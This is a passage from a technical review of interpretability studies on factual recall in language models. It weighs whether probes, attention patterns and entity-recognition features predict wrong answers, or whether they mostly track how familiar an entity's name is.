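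The extra information may not be about knowledge. A probe on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B reached 0.625 over all answers by using surface features of the text. Question difficulty may also contribute. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty.

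For recalled facts, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection Without Correction* that the length-adjusted probability of the answer beat the probe on 500 TriviaQA questions in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the answer probability scored 0.752 and the probe 0.671. A probe with a lower score may still add information to output confidence. In Wang's full sample for Qwen3-8B, the output measures together reached 0.705, and adding the probe raised that to 0.794. The mix of errors probably matters too, since Cheang and colleagues found that detectors work much better on unassociated hallucinations than on associated ones.

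### Tracking correctness or the model's own judgement

A signal can carry information that token probability lacks and still be a poor guide to the truth, because it may track the model's assessment of its answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than at predicting whether the answer was correct. Calibrated token probabilities did track correctness.

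Kumaran and colleagues measured such a signal directly. Gemma answered each question and chose one of ten confidence ratings. In a new prompt, it then read the question and its own answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers took the hidden state at the line break right after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. They trained a probe on these states to predict the coming yes or no, without using the true answers as labels. Its score correlated with other measures as follows:

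| Measure | All answers | 1,764 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the yes-or-no verdict | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correctness | 0.46 | (constant) |
| Mean log-probability of the answer | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Correctness doesn't vary among wrong answers, so the correlation of 0.83 must reflect the model's judgement. The model judged leniently, approving 98 per cent of its right answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones. A signal that copied its yes-or-no verdict exactly would have an AUROC for correctness of only (0.98 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.65. The probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, but it would be very misleading to read that figure as a measure of error detection.

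Token probability and the internal signal are both related to correctness, and looking only at wrong answers removes the correlation this creates. The correlation of 0.02 among wrong answers therefore doesn't show that the two are unrelated overall. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between log-probability and correctness. Holding correctness fixed would then reduce the overall correlation of 0.21 to about 0.03, close to the observed value. So each measure may contain information about correctness that the other lacks.

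The signal may also contain some information about knowledge. Among 856 wrong answers that the model later changed, the signal predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while predictions from the model's visible behaviour were no better than guessing. Kumaran and colleagues found that the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to that of a probe for how reliably the model could answer the question, and they treat the two signals as independent. Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of independence, because scores along them can still correlate when the hidden states vary more in some directions than in others.

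To test whether the signal plays a causal role, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens in the checking prompt with averages. The model then lost almost all of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break recovered about three quarters of that ability. Removing that state alone had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carries the same information. The signal can influence how the model checks its answer, but it can't explain why recall failed, because it arises only after the answer is complete.

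## Weaker subject processing and weaker attention to the subject

The three-step account of recall suggests that errors might start when early layers fail to add the needed information to the subject's hidden state, or when later attention fails to carry that information to the end of the prompt. In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers reported signs of both failures, but neither group matched correct and wrong answers for popularity. In 2025, a third group divided the wrong answers in a way that happens to remove most of the imbalance in popularity, and most of the difference also disappeared.

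### A weak trace of the answer at the subject

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 on about 80,000 fill-in prompts from ParaRel. They counted a fact as known if the model's most probable capitalised token began the true answer. By this rule, Llama-2 got 50 per cent of its questions right, Pythia 25 per cent and GPT-J 27 per cent.

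To find the answer inside the model, they used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into scores for output tokens as if it came from the last layer. They applied it to what each MLP added at the subject's last token. If the true answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they took the model to have retrieved enough about the subject. This was the case for the vast majority of correct answers. They then sorted the wrong answers by the same test:

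| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment errors (true answer never in the top 1%) | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Extraction errors (true answer in the top 1%, but not chosen) | 78% | 70% | 33% |

They attributed enrichment errors to early MLPs that supply too little information about the subject, and extraction errors to late attention heads that select the wrong attribute.

The threshold is looser than it sounds. If an unrelated token had a 1 per cent chance of passing in each of 32 independent layers, it would pass in at least one layer 28 per cent of the time. Similarity between neighbouring layers lowers that figure, but common answers such as country names may rank high for any subject, which would raise it. Some extraction errors could therefore be cases where the model never retrieved the answer.

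Yu and colleagues do not report matching right and wrong answers on popularity, name length, relation or confidence. They describe the subjects of enrichment errors as relatively unknown, as would be expected if popularity were a confound, but they did not measure popularity. Instead, they measured association by the inner product of the subject's and the answer's input vectors, which averaged 0.47 for enrichment errors and 1.17 for extraction errors. Comparing two kinds of error can't show whether correct answers would still differ from errors at equal popularity. The results on confidence are also unclear. Yu and colleagues describe the models as less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the reported entropy is lower for those errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76).

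Another likely confound is that some subjects' names contain the answer, as in the sample prompts "Honda RA272 is produced by" and "The capital city of Porto District is". An MLP could promote that answer even if the model had learned nothing about the car or the district. Models will tend to get such questions right, which strengthens the average trace of the answer in the known group. The labels also contain mistakes. One of the three published examples of an extraction error is Llama-2's correct statement that Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia; the answer key lists Germany.

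The finding about late attention follows partly from how the comparison is set up. A model's final scores depend on the sum of what its attention and MLP layers add, and in every error that sum favours a wrong token. Yu and colleagues found that attention favoured the true answer over other attributes of the subject much less in errors. Any component that pushes towards the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, would show the same pattern. Measuring how strongly attention favours the answer the model gives would be more informative.

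The researchers also tested these sites by intervention. They added random noise to the subject's input vectors and kept the noise samples that made the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. They then swapped individual components' outputs between the normal and noisy runs. The largest effects came from early MLPs at the subject for enrichment errors and from late attention for extraction errors.

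This is good evidence that these sites contribute to the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence that they failed to supply the right one, because random noise can't give a model a fact it lacks. The noise probably helped by weakening the link between the name and the wrong answer. It also left most errors far from fixed. On average, the logarithm of the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's fell from 11.7 to 2.3. If these are natural logarithms, the wrong answer was still about ten times as probable.

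Yu and colleagues then designed a fine-tuning method based on their diagnosis. On rephrased versions of its training questions, Llama-2 reached 47.6 per cent accuracy with this method and 41.8 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. But the method targets MLP and attention outputs in layers 20 to 25 of 32, well above the early MLPs they blame for enrichment errors, so the improvement doesn't confirm that those MLPs cause the errors.

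Even if processing at the subject really is weaker, the model may still have stored the fact. In 10 of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, popularity affected the recall of encoded facts substantially more than it affected encoding. An enrichment error could therefore be a failure to retrieve a stored fact, and such failures would also be related to popularity.

### Attention to the subject and SAT Probe

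Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported weaker attention to the subject a year earlier. They tested the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2 on more than 40,000 prompts in ten sets. The largest set covered the birth years of 13,631 basketball players. The smallest model got 18 per cent of these right and the largest 66 per cent.

Their main measure is the attention contribution, the vector that one attention head carries from a subject token to the final token of the prompt:

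contribution = A × (x W_V) W_O

Here A is the attention weight that the final token gives to the subject token, x is the subject token's hidden state from the previous layer, and W_V and W_O are matrices that the head learned in training. The length of this vector measures how much the subject adds to the final token. It can be small because A is small, or because the subject's hidden state holds little that the head carries forward. A weak contribution may therefore come from weak subject processing as well as weak attention.

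For the birth-year questions, accuracy rose with the total contribution from the player's name. Yuksekgonul and colleagues illustrate this with a plot of the model's 25 most confident and 25 least confident answers, where the contribution is strong in the first group and weak in the second. Because the groups were chosen by confidence, this comparison can't separate attention's link with correctness from its link with confidence.

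SAT Probe uses only the attention weights A. For each head in each layer, it takes the largest weight that the final token gives to any token of the subject. A logistic regression then combines them:

estimated probability of a correct answer = σ(w · A + b)

In this formula, A is the list of those weights, w holds one learned coefficient for each head, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A has 1,024 weights for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5,120 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The coefficients can be positive or negative, so a high AUROC shows that the pattern of attention predicts errors, but not that the model attends less to the subject when it is wrong. The claim about weaker attention is based on the contribution measurements.

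For the two smaller models and most of the question sets, attention weights from the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as weights from all of them. The signal therefore appears well before the model finishes computing its answer. This would be expected whether attention reflects successful recall or familiarity with the name.

### What the attention study controlled for

To check whether popularity might be involved, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a regression to predict a player's number of Wikidata site links from the attention weights alone. On held-out players, the predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.65 with the true numbers in all three models. They ran this test only on the 4,022 players with at least 15 links, because they found less meaningful signal below that.

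Attention therefore contains a lot of information about popularity. The next question is whether it predicts errors better than popularity does. These are the AUROCs for the four relations with popularity data, where "combined" means a probe that uses both confidence and attention:

| Model and question | Popularity | Confidence | SAT Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, basketball players | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
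| 7B, football teams | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 7B, films | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 7B, songs | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 13B, basketball players | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 13B, football teams | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 13B, films | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 13B, songs | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 70B, basketball players | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 70B, football teams | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
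| 70B, films | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 70B, songs | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

SAT Probe outperforms popularity in every row, though by only 0.01 for football teams in the largest model. When the researchers trained one probe for all relations together, it scored 0.71 on those questions, compared with 0.76 for popularity.

Confidence also beats attention in every row, and adding attention to confidence raises the AUROC in only four of the 12. It helps more on the other question sets, for which the researchers had no usable popularity data. The combined probe beats confidence in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and question set overall. On questions about people's mother tongues, confidence scores 0.80 to 0.89 and attention 0.96 to 0.98. The attention scores might reflect the origin of a name rather than recall, since a French-looking name makes French an easy guess. The appendix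 lists popularity at 0.50 for this set only because the data were missing.

One of the study's comparisons holds both the player's popularity and the wording of the prompt fixed by putting the same question to two sizes of Llama-2. The researchers compared the models' attention contributions after scaling them to each model's maximum. When only the larger model answered correctly, it also tended to show relatively more attention to the name. The larger model may still be more familiar with that player, however.

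### Why a better score than popularity is not a matched comparison

SAT Probe could outperform popularity just by measuring familiarity more accurately than site links do, without detecting anything else. The signal in the invented example outperformed an inaccurate popularity measure in the same way.

The basketball result shows how inaccurate the site links would have to be as a measure of familiarity. Suppose attention in the 7-billion-parameter model perfectly reflected the model's familiarity with a player, and nothing else. With normally distributed scores, familiarity alone would produce the observed 0.81 for attention and 0.74 for site links if the links correlated with familiarity at about 0.73 within each group of answers. That would not make them an unusually poor proxy. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counted how often entities appear in the database Wikidata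 and in Dolma, an open training corpus, and found a correlation of only 0.29 between the two counts on a logarithmic scale. Its Wikidata count differs from the number of site links, but both come from the same database and serve the same purpose.

Merullo and colleagues predicted term frequencies from a model's representations, which shows that internal measurements can also contain a surprising amount of information about training data. Familiarity is a less convincing explanation for films in the largest model, because site links would have to correlate with familiarity as weakly as about 0.2 to explain why attention scores 0.73 and popularity 0.55. Something else probably contributes, though it could be another confound, such as title length. The probe doesn't adjust for length, whereas *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) includes the token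 count when it relates attention to errors.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues combined attention only with confidence. They did not add attention to a baseline that already contained popularity, or run SAT Probe within narrow popularity bands. Their results also do not establish whether weak attention causes errors. Weak attention could instead be a by-product of an unfamiliar name, and Ferrando and colleagues later found that steering entity-recognition features changes attention to the subject.

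### Errors that rely on the subject and errors that do not

Cheang and colleagues instead asked whether all wrong answers look alike inside the model. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's output shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of distance between two probability distributions. They call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its shift is larger than the average for correct answers.

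The groups differ greatly in popularity, measured by monthly page views. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B:

| | Number of facts | Share of lowest popularity band | Share of highest popularity band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 94% | 34% |

Mistral-7B gave 3,354 correct answers, 1,284 associated hallucinations and 7,655 unassociated ones. In both models, therefore, an ordinary comparison of right and wrong answers would mainly compare correct answers about popular people with unassociated hallucinations about obscure ones.

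Unassociated hallucinations show both weaknesses that the earlier studies described. In LLaMA's middle layers, the subject's hidden state vector is slightly shorter than for correct answers, and the attention contribution from the subject is smaller. The final token's hidden state also varies less across prompts. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between these states (1 means they point the same way) is about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.2 for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues suggest that when little information about the subject reaches the final token, its state mostly reflects the prompt template.

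Associated hallucinations look much more like correct answers. Their subject states have about the same norm, their attention contributions are large, and their final states are about as varied. The resemblance also affected training. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82 per cent of unassociated cases, 28 per cent of associated cases and 29.5 per cent of those it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new associated cases.

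A strong link to the subject therefore does not show that an answer is right. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, reached a similar conclusion on a different task, in which a model chooses between two people who might fit a description. They neutralised one keyword, such as an award or a field of study, and measured how far the model's preference moved. The average shift was 0.45 for 454 wrong choices and 0.50 for 612 right ones. Wrong and right choices differed more in how the keywords combined. For wrong choices, 19.3 per cent of keyword pairs pushed towards different people, compared with 13.7 per cent for right choices.

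Tong and colleagues also trained three models further on facts about fictional people, varying how often one fact about a person appeared. More exposure made all three models more likely to choose that person later. Since the researchers set the frequencies themselves, real-world popularity can't explain this result. It supports the idea that frequent exposure can produce wrong answers as well as right ones, as when a model says Obama was born in Chicago.

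### Detection when popularity no longer helps

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to tell correct answers from each kind of hallucination. One used the hidden state of the subject's last token, one used attention weights in the manner of SAT Probe, and one used the hidden state of the final token. They compared these with two simple predictors, the answer's token probability and the subject's page views. The AUROCs were:

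| Predictor | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Final token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Subject popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

With unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA's probes beat popularity by only 0.04 to 0.06. The knowledge-free signal in the invented example beat it by at least as much, so the probes' high scores are poor evidence that they detect missing knowledge.

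The comparison with associated hallucinations is more useful, because in LLaMA popularity and answer probability both fall to about 0.5. Correct answers and associated hallucinations are nearly balanced on both, so neither can explain much of what the probes still detect. This balance is also better evidence of similar familiarity than balance achieved by matching on page views, since matching makes page views equal by selection and can leave true familiarity unequal. Nobody selected these facts by page views, so if the groups differed much in familiarity, their page views should differ too, unless errors in the page-view measure happened to cancel the difference.

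The probes' scores of 0.58 to 0.69 are therefore a rough estimate of how well internal signals predict correctness once popularity and token probability no longer help. By this estimate, the final token's hidden state keeps a little under half of its advantage over guessing, the subject's hidden state keeps a little over a third, and attention keeps about a fifth. The gap in the length of the subject's hidden state almost disappears.

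Some difference remains, at least in LLaMA. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.66 to 0.72 for the final-token probe and 0.53 to 0.63 for the attention probe. In the first version of the study, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues called the hidden states of correct answers and associated hallucinations "indistinguishable". Their 2026 version says that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the results better.

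The estimate is less certain for Mistral. Popularity scores 0.52 for associated hallucinations in the main results but 0.57 in an appendix table, which is almost the same as the attention probe's score. The probe's confidence interval extends down to 0.50.

Confidence is not fully balanced in either model. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, the consistency of those answers separated correct answers from associated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.62. The attention probe in LLaMA scores lower, and the subject probe scores only slightly higher. The subject probe's remaining signal could therefore largely overlap with a kind of confidence that token probability does not capture. This overlap would make the signal less useful as a detector, but not spurious, because confidence is a mediator.

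The mix of relations could also contribute. Cheang and colleagues report no matching across their four relations. The final token's hidden state almost certainly encodes which relation the prompt is about. If associated hallucinations are more common for fathers than for birth dates, a probe could do better than chance by detecting the relation alone.

### What sorting errors by attention can hide

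Cheang and colleagues used attention to define associated hallucinations, so, as they acknowledge, a strong attention contribution in that class is expected. As independent support, they note that disturbing the subject's hidden state also changes the output strongly. But the final token can receive information about the subject only through attention, directly or by way of other tokens, so the two interventions largely test the same dependence.

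The threshold also applies only to wrong answers, so every associated hallucination relies on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while many correct answers rely on it less. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below the threshold and the other half rely on the subject about as much as the associated hallucinations do. A signal that measured only reliance on the subject, and counted high reliance as a sign of error, would then reach an AUROC of 0.75, which is higher than any of the probes. Part of the surviving 0.58 to 0.69 could therefore come from the sorting rule. If so, the probe would be using stronger attention to the subject as a sign of error, the reverse of the original claim. Applying the same threshold to the correct answers would remove this problem.

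The sorting could also make the surviving difference too small. Suppose LLaMA has stored the name of someone's father, but attention fails to carry it to the final token, and the model outputs a wrong name. Blocking that attention would change the output very little, so the error would count as unassociated, along with errors about people about whom the model has stored almost nothing. The comparison with associated hallucinations would then exclude the failures that Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed. It can show that many errors occur despite strong attention to the subject, but it can't rule out that weak attention causes some errors.

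A better test would keep all the errors and match them with correct answers on popularity. LLaMA's results make this possible because both groups are large in the highest popularity band, where 52 per cent of the answers are correct and 48 per cent are wrong. A researcher could split that band further, stay within a single relation and compare names with the same number of tokens. If wrong answers still showed shorter subject-state vectors or weaker attention, popularity would be a much less likely explanation, and the result would not depend on how the errors were sorted.

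## Features that separate familiar from unfamiliar entities

A model may attend weakly to a subject only because the name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names, and boosting these features changes how much the model attends to the subject. They interpret the features as a kind of knowledge awareness, meaning that the model represents whether it can recall facts about an entity. The features might instead reflect only how often the name appeared in the training data.

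### How the features were found

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They asked the model for several attributes of each, such as a song's artist, album, year and genre. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got none right, and dropped the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden state at the last token of each name, and recorded how often each feature was active (above zero). The score for a known-entity feature is:

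separation score = share of known entities where it is active − share of unknown entities where it is active

For an unknown-entity feature, the subtraction is reversed. To find a feature that works for more than one kind of entity, the researchers calculated the score separately for players, films, songs and cities, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four. They excluded features that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens from ordinary text. The best features were in the middle layers.

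In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen known-entity feature is active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

As a further check, the researchers used 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which they give as August 2024:

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
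|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The result for new songs suggests that the features track whether an entity appeared in the training text, not how popular it is, since a new song can be a hit without appearing there. The result doesn't separate familiarity from knowledge, because these songs were absent from the training text and the model learned nothing about them.

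### Why dropping the middle widens the popularity gap

The earlier invented example had 500 popular subjects, with 80 per cent of answers right, and 500 obscure ones, with 20 per cent right. Suppose each subject now gets three questions, and the answers are independent within each class. The share of popular subjects in each group depends on the sorting rule:

| Rule | Popular share of known group | Popular share of unknown group | Gap |
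|---|---|---|---|
| One question: right or wrong | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| At least two right, against all others | 90% | 10% | 0.79 |
| At least two right, against none right | 90% | 2% | 0.88 |

A feature active on every popular subject and no obscure one would have a separation score equal to the gap. Under the last rule, that score would be 0.88, with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the feature carried no information about any particular fact.

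The rule also makes matching harder, because only four of the 500 popular subjects would be in the unknown group, compared with 256 of the obscure ones. Ferrando and colleagues wanted a reasonable separation rather than perfect labels, which is sensible for finding candidate features. But the rule discards some familiar names about which the model gets few facts right, so it is a poor basis for deciding what the features track.

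Their appendices contain no control for popularity or name length. They do test a related explanation, that the features only reflect how predictable a token is. Across ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the current token was at most 0.07, which they call negligible.

The correlation of 0.067 between the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B and token probability is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The feature is active on just 0.6 per cent of tokens, so its correlation with anything that varies across all tokens will be small. If we treat the feature as simply on or off, a difference of one standard deviation in token probability between "on" and "off" tokens would produce a correlation of only about 0.08. The correlations for the unknown-entity features were between 0 and 0.05, which gives little sign that they mark improbable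 tokens. Comparing known and unknown names that are equally predictable would be a more direct test.

### What changes when researchers boost the features

The researchers boosted features by steering, used random features boosted by the same amount as controls, and measured three effects.

Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, for all four types of entity. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't reduce them at all.

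These pushes were about twice the length of the hidden state, and the result depended on their size. Without a push, Gemma gave Berlin as the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his surname to Barnhart.

**Attention.** Some attention heads in the upper layers carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. For Kawhi Leonard, for instance, one of them promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend more to known entities. Boosting the unknown-entity feature weakened attention even to known names, and boosting the known-entity feature strengthened attention to unknown ones. The researchers compared each effect with those of ten random features:

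| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention significantly more | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity feature did better, with a significant difference in nine of ten tests.

**Stated certainty.** The model was asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, and its scores for "yes" and "no" were compared. Boosting the unknown-entity feature moved the answer towards "no" for known entities. Boosting the known-entity feature moved it slightly towards "yes" for unknown entities, where the model already leaned towards "yes". A random feature served as the control.

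These experiments are good evidence that the features influence behaviour, and the comparison with random features makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. But like other interventions, they don't remove the confounds in the groups used to choose the features. A signal that tracked only familiarity could have all three effects if chat training had taught the model to refuse questions about unfamiliar names.

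Ferrando and colleagues came closer to studying individual answers in a separate search on chat models. They excluded refusals and looked for features whose activity just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature in Gemma 2B is also active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. It reached an AUROC of 0.73, but popularity alone often reached about 0.74 in the attention study. The two studies used different models and questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, without a popularity control, 0.73 is weak evidence that the feature tracks knowledge of the requested fact.

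### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In their account, the model declines to answer by default. Features for known entities suppress this default, so the model can answer questions about familiar names but still declines when a name is unfamiliar.

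VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes the researchers saying that the features become active when the model is asked about "something it knows". The article adds that the mechanism can misfire when the model recognises an entity but lacks the specific knowledge. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress a refusal even if the model can't answer a question about him.

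This explanation of errors requires the features to respond to something broader than the requested fact. If they were active only when the model had stored that fact, Karpathy's name wouldn't suppress the refusal. Familiarity fits this explanation well, but the features could also signal that the model knows a fair amount about Karpathy in general.

Whether refusal is the default seems to depend on the model. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. It refused only questions about events after its training cutoff, and a search of 32,768 features found none that marked wrong answers in general. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 per cent of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, which looks more like the account of Claude. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from training after pretraining.

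Qwen may still have entity-recognition features, because the search covered only the final token of the prompt in the last layer, while Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the middle layers at the name. Qwen could also detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

Including obscure but real entities can help separate familiarity from the oddness of an invented name. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test set had 42 famous, 42 obscure but real, and 42 invented entities in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka asked the models to say in one sentence who or what each entity was.

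The study's main signal measures how concentrated the activity is inside an MLP layer at the last token of the prompt. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, then:

- pᵢ = aᵢ² / (sum of all aⱼ²)
- concentration = sum of pᵢ²
- entropy = −sum of pᵢ log pᵢ

If the activity is spread evenly over n neurons, the concentration is 1/n. Brzezinka reports the better of the two measures in its best layer. These are the AUROCs for athletes:

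| Model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

With shuffled labels, the same search for the best layer and measure reached 0.70 to 0.72 at the 95th percentile for famous versus invented names, so the 0.70 in the last column may be due to chance.

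The signal separates famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly, even though all the names are real. Name length explains little of this separation. Token count alone scored 0.69 with the tokeniser of the two smaller models and 0.52 with that of the two larger ones.

The signal also seems to depend on what was in the particular model's training data. Brzezinka ran the same test on two Gemma-4 models, which don't specialise in Polish. The test separated famous from invented cities and writers about as well in these models as in Bielik, with scores of 0.92 to 1.00. The scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.87 for athletes and musicians, whose famous names were the most local to Poland.

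### Whether the signal predicts correct answers

Bielik recognised athletes much more reliably than it described them accurately. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model grade them. Under strict grading, the smallest model got all five answers right for 0 of 42 athletes, and the larger ones did so for 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient rubric, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Many of the failed answers identified the athlete correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

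The 1.5B model separated famous from obscure athletes at 0.99, even though it did not give five fully correct answers about any of them under the strict rule. This is some evidence against the idea that the signal tracks reliable knowledge. The result fits better with the weaker idea that the signal tracks whether the model has any information about the person, because the small model could often identify the athlete.

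The comparison that comes closest to matching on popularity uses only the famous athletes and separates those the model described correctly from those it didn't. Eight combinations of model and grading threshold had at least eight athletes in each group. In these comparisons, the concentration and entropy measures scored 0.68 to 0.78, and a probe scored 0.58 to 0.93. With only 42 athletes and many layers to search, scores in the 0.70s are easy to get by chance.

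The probe's best score was 0.93, in the 11B model, on a comparison of 33 correctly described athletes with nine others. Brzezinka calls this result suggestive. Even famous athletes may differ in how familiar their names are to the model, so the comparison would still need a control for popularity even if the effect is real.

Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy is a better guide to correctness, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but this result doesn't show that it detects correctness among equally familiar athletes. The figure comes from all 126 athletes, including obscure and invented ones, and only famous athletes could count as correct. A signal that only identified the famous athletes would have scored 0.89 for the 11B model, because it would rank all 19 correct cases above the 84 obscure and invented athletes and tie them with the other 23 famous ones. The same calculation gives 0.86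 for the 7B model and 0.84 for the 4.5B model, compared with 0.83 and 0.78 for semantic entropy.

The models' familiarity signal also led to almost no refusals. Bielik refused twice in 2,520 answers, even though two thirds of the answers concerned obscure or invented athletes. The request for a single sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B still refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and seven of the famous ones. This difference supports the view that refusal depends heavily on how developers train a model after pretraining.

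### Whether spelling gives an invented name away

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about real entities and 50 about invented ones, including one about the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards.

But the input vectors already separated many of the names. Classifying by the length of the name token's input vector was 83 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This vector depends only on the token, since the model hasn't yet combined it with other words. Invented country names such as Norlandia and Karvistan probably contain unusual fragments, so a classifier can detect them without information about which countries exist.

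The model's refusals may reflect the same problem. In a harder set of questions, it refused 40 per cent of those with obviously invented names and 13 per cent of those with more plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The two groups of questions also covered different kinds of fact, so spelling may not explain the whole difference. Galeone and colleagues used this set to study refusals and didn't report how well the probe detected the plausible invented names.

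Spelling alone can't explain all the evidence. "Turquoise Submarine" is made of ordinary words, yet it activates the unknown-entity feature. In the Bielik models, the signal separates obscure real athletes from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, which roughly indicates how much an invented name's form can contribute. The signal separates famous from obscure athletes much better, and that comparison involves no invented names. Galeone and colleagues report that a single attention head separated common from obscure real entities at 0.993.

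They found a feature that was active on 88 per cent of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 didn't change refusals. This partly conflicts with the steering results of Ferrando and colleagues. The conflict could arise because the feature was in layer 22, after the layer 18 and layer 20 heads whose attention Ferrando and colleagues had changed, and because multiplying a feature has no effect where its activation is zero.

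In another test, Galeone and colleagues added the direction separating the average states for invented and real entities, and the model refused less often. A signal can therefore detect unfamiliar names very well without being the one that determines whether the model refuses.

### Self-knowledge or familiarity

On the self-knowledge reading, the features represent the model's ability to recall facts about an entity. Ferrando and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the result "shows that models can have self-knowledge". In another version, they write more cautiously that it "suggests that models might".

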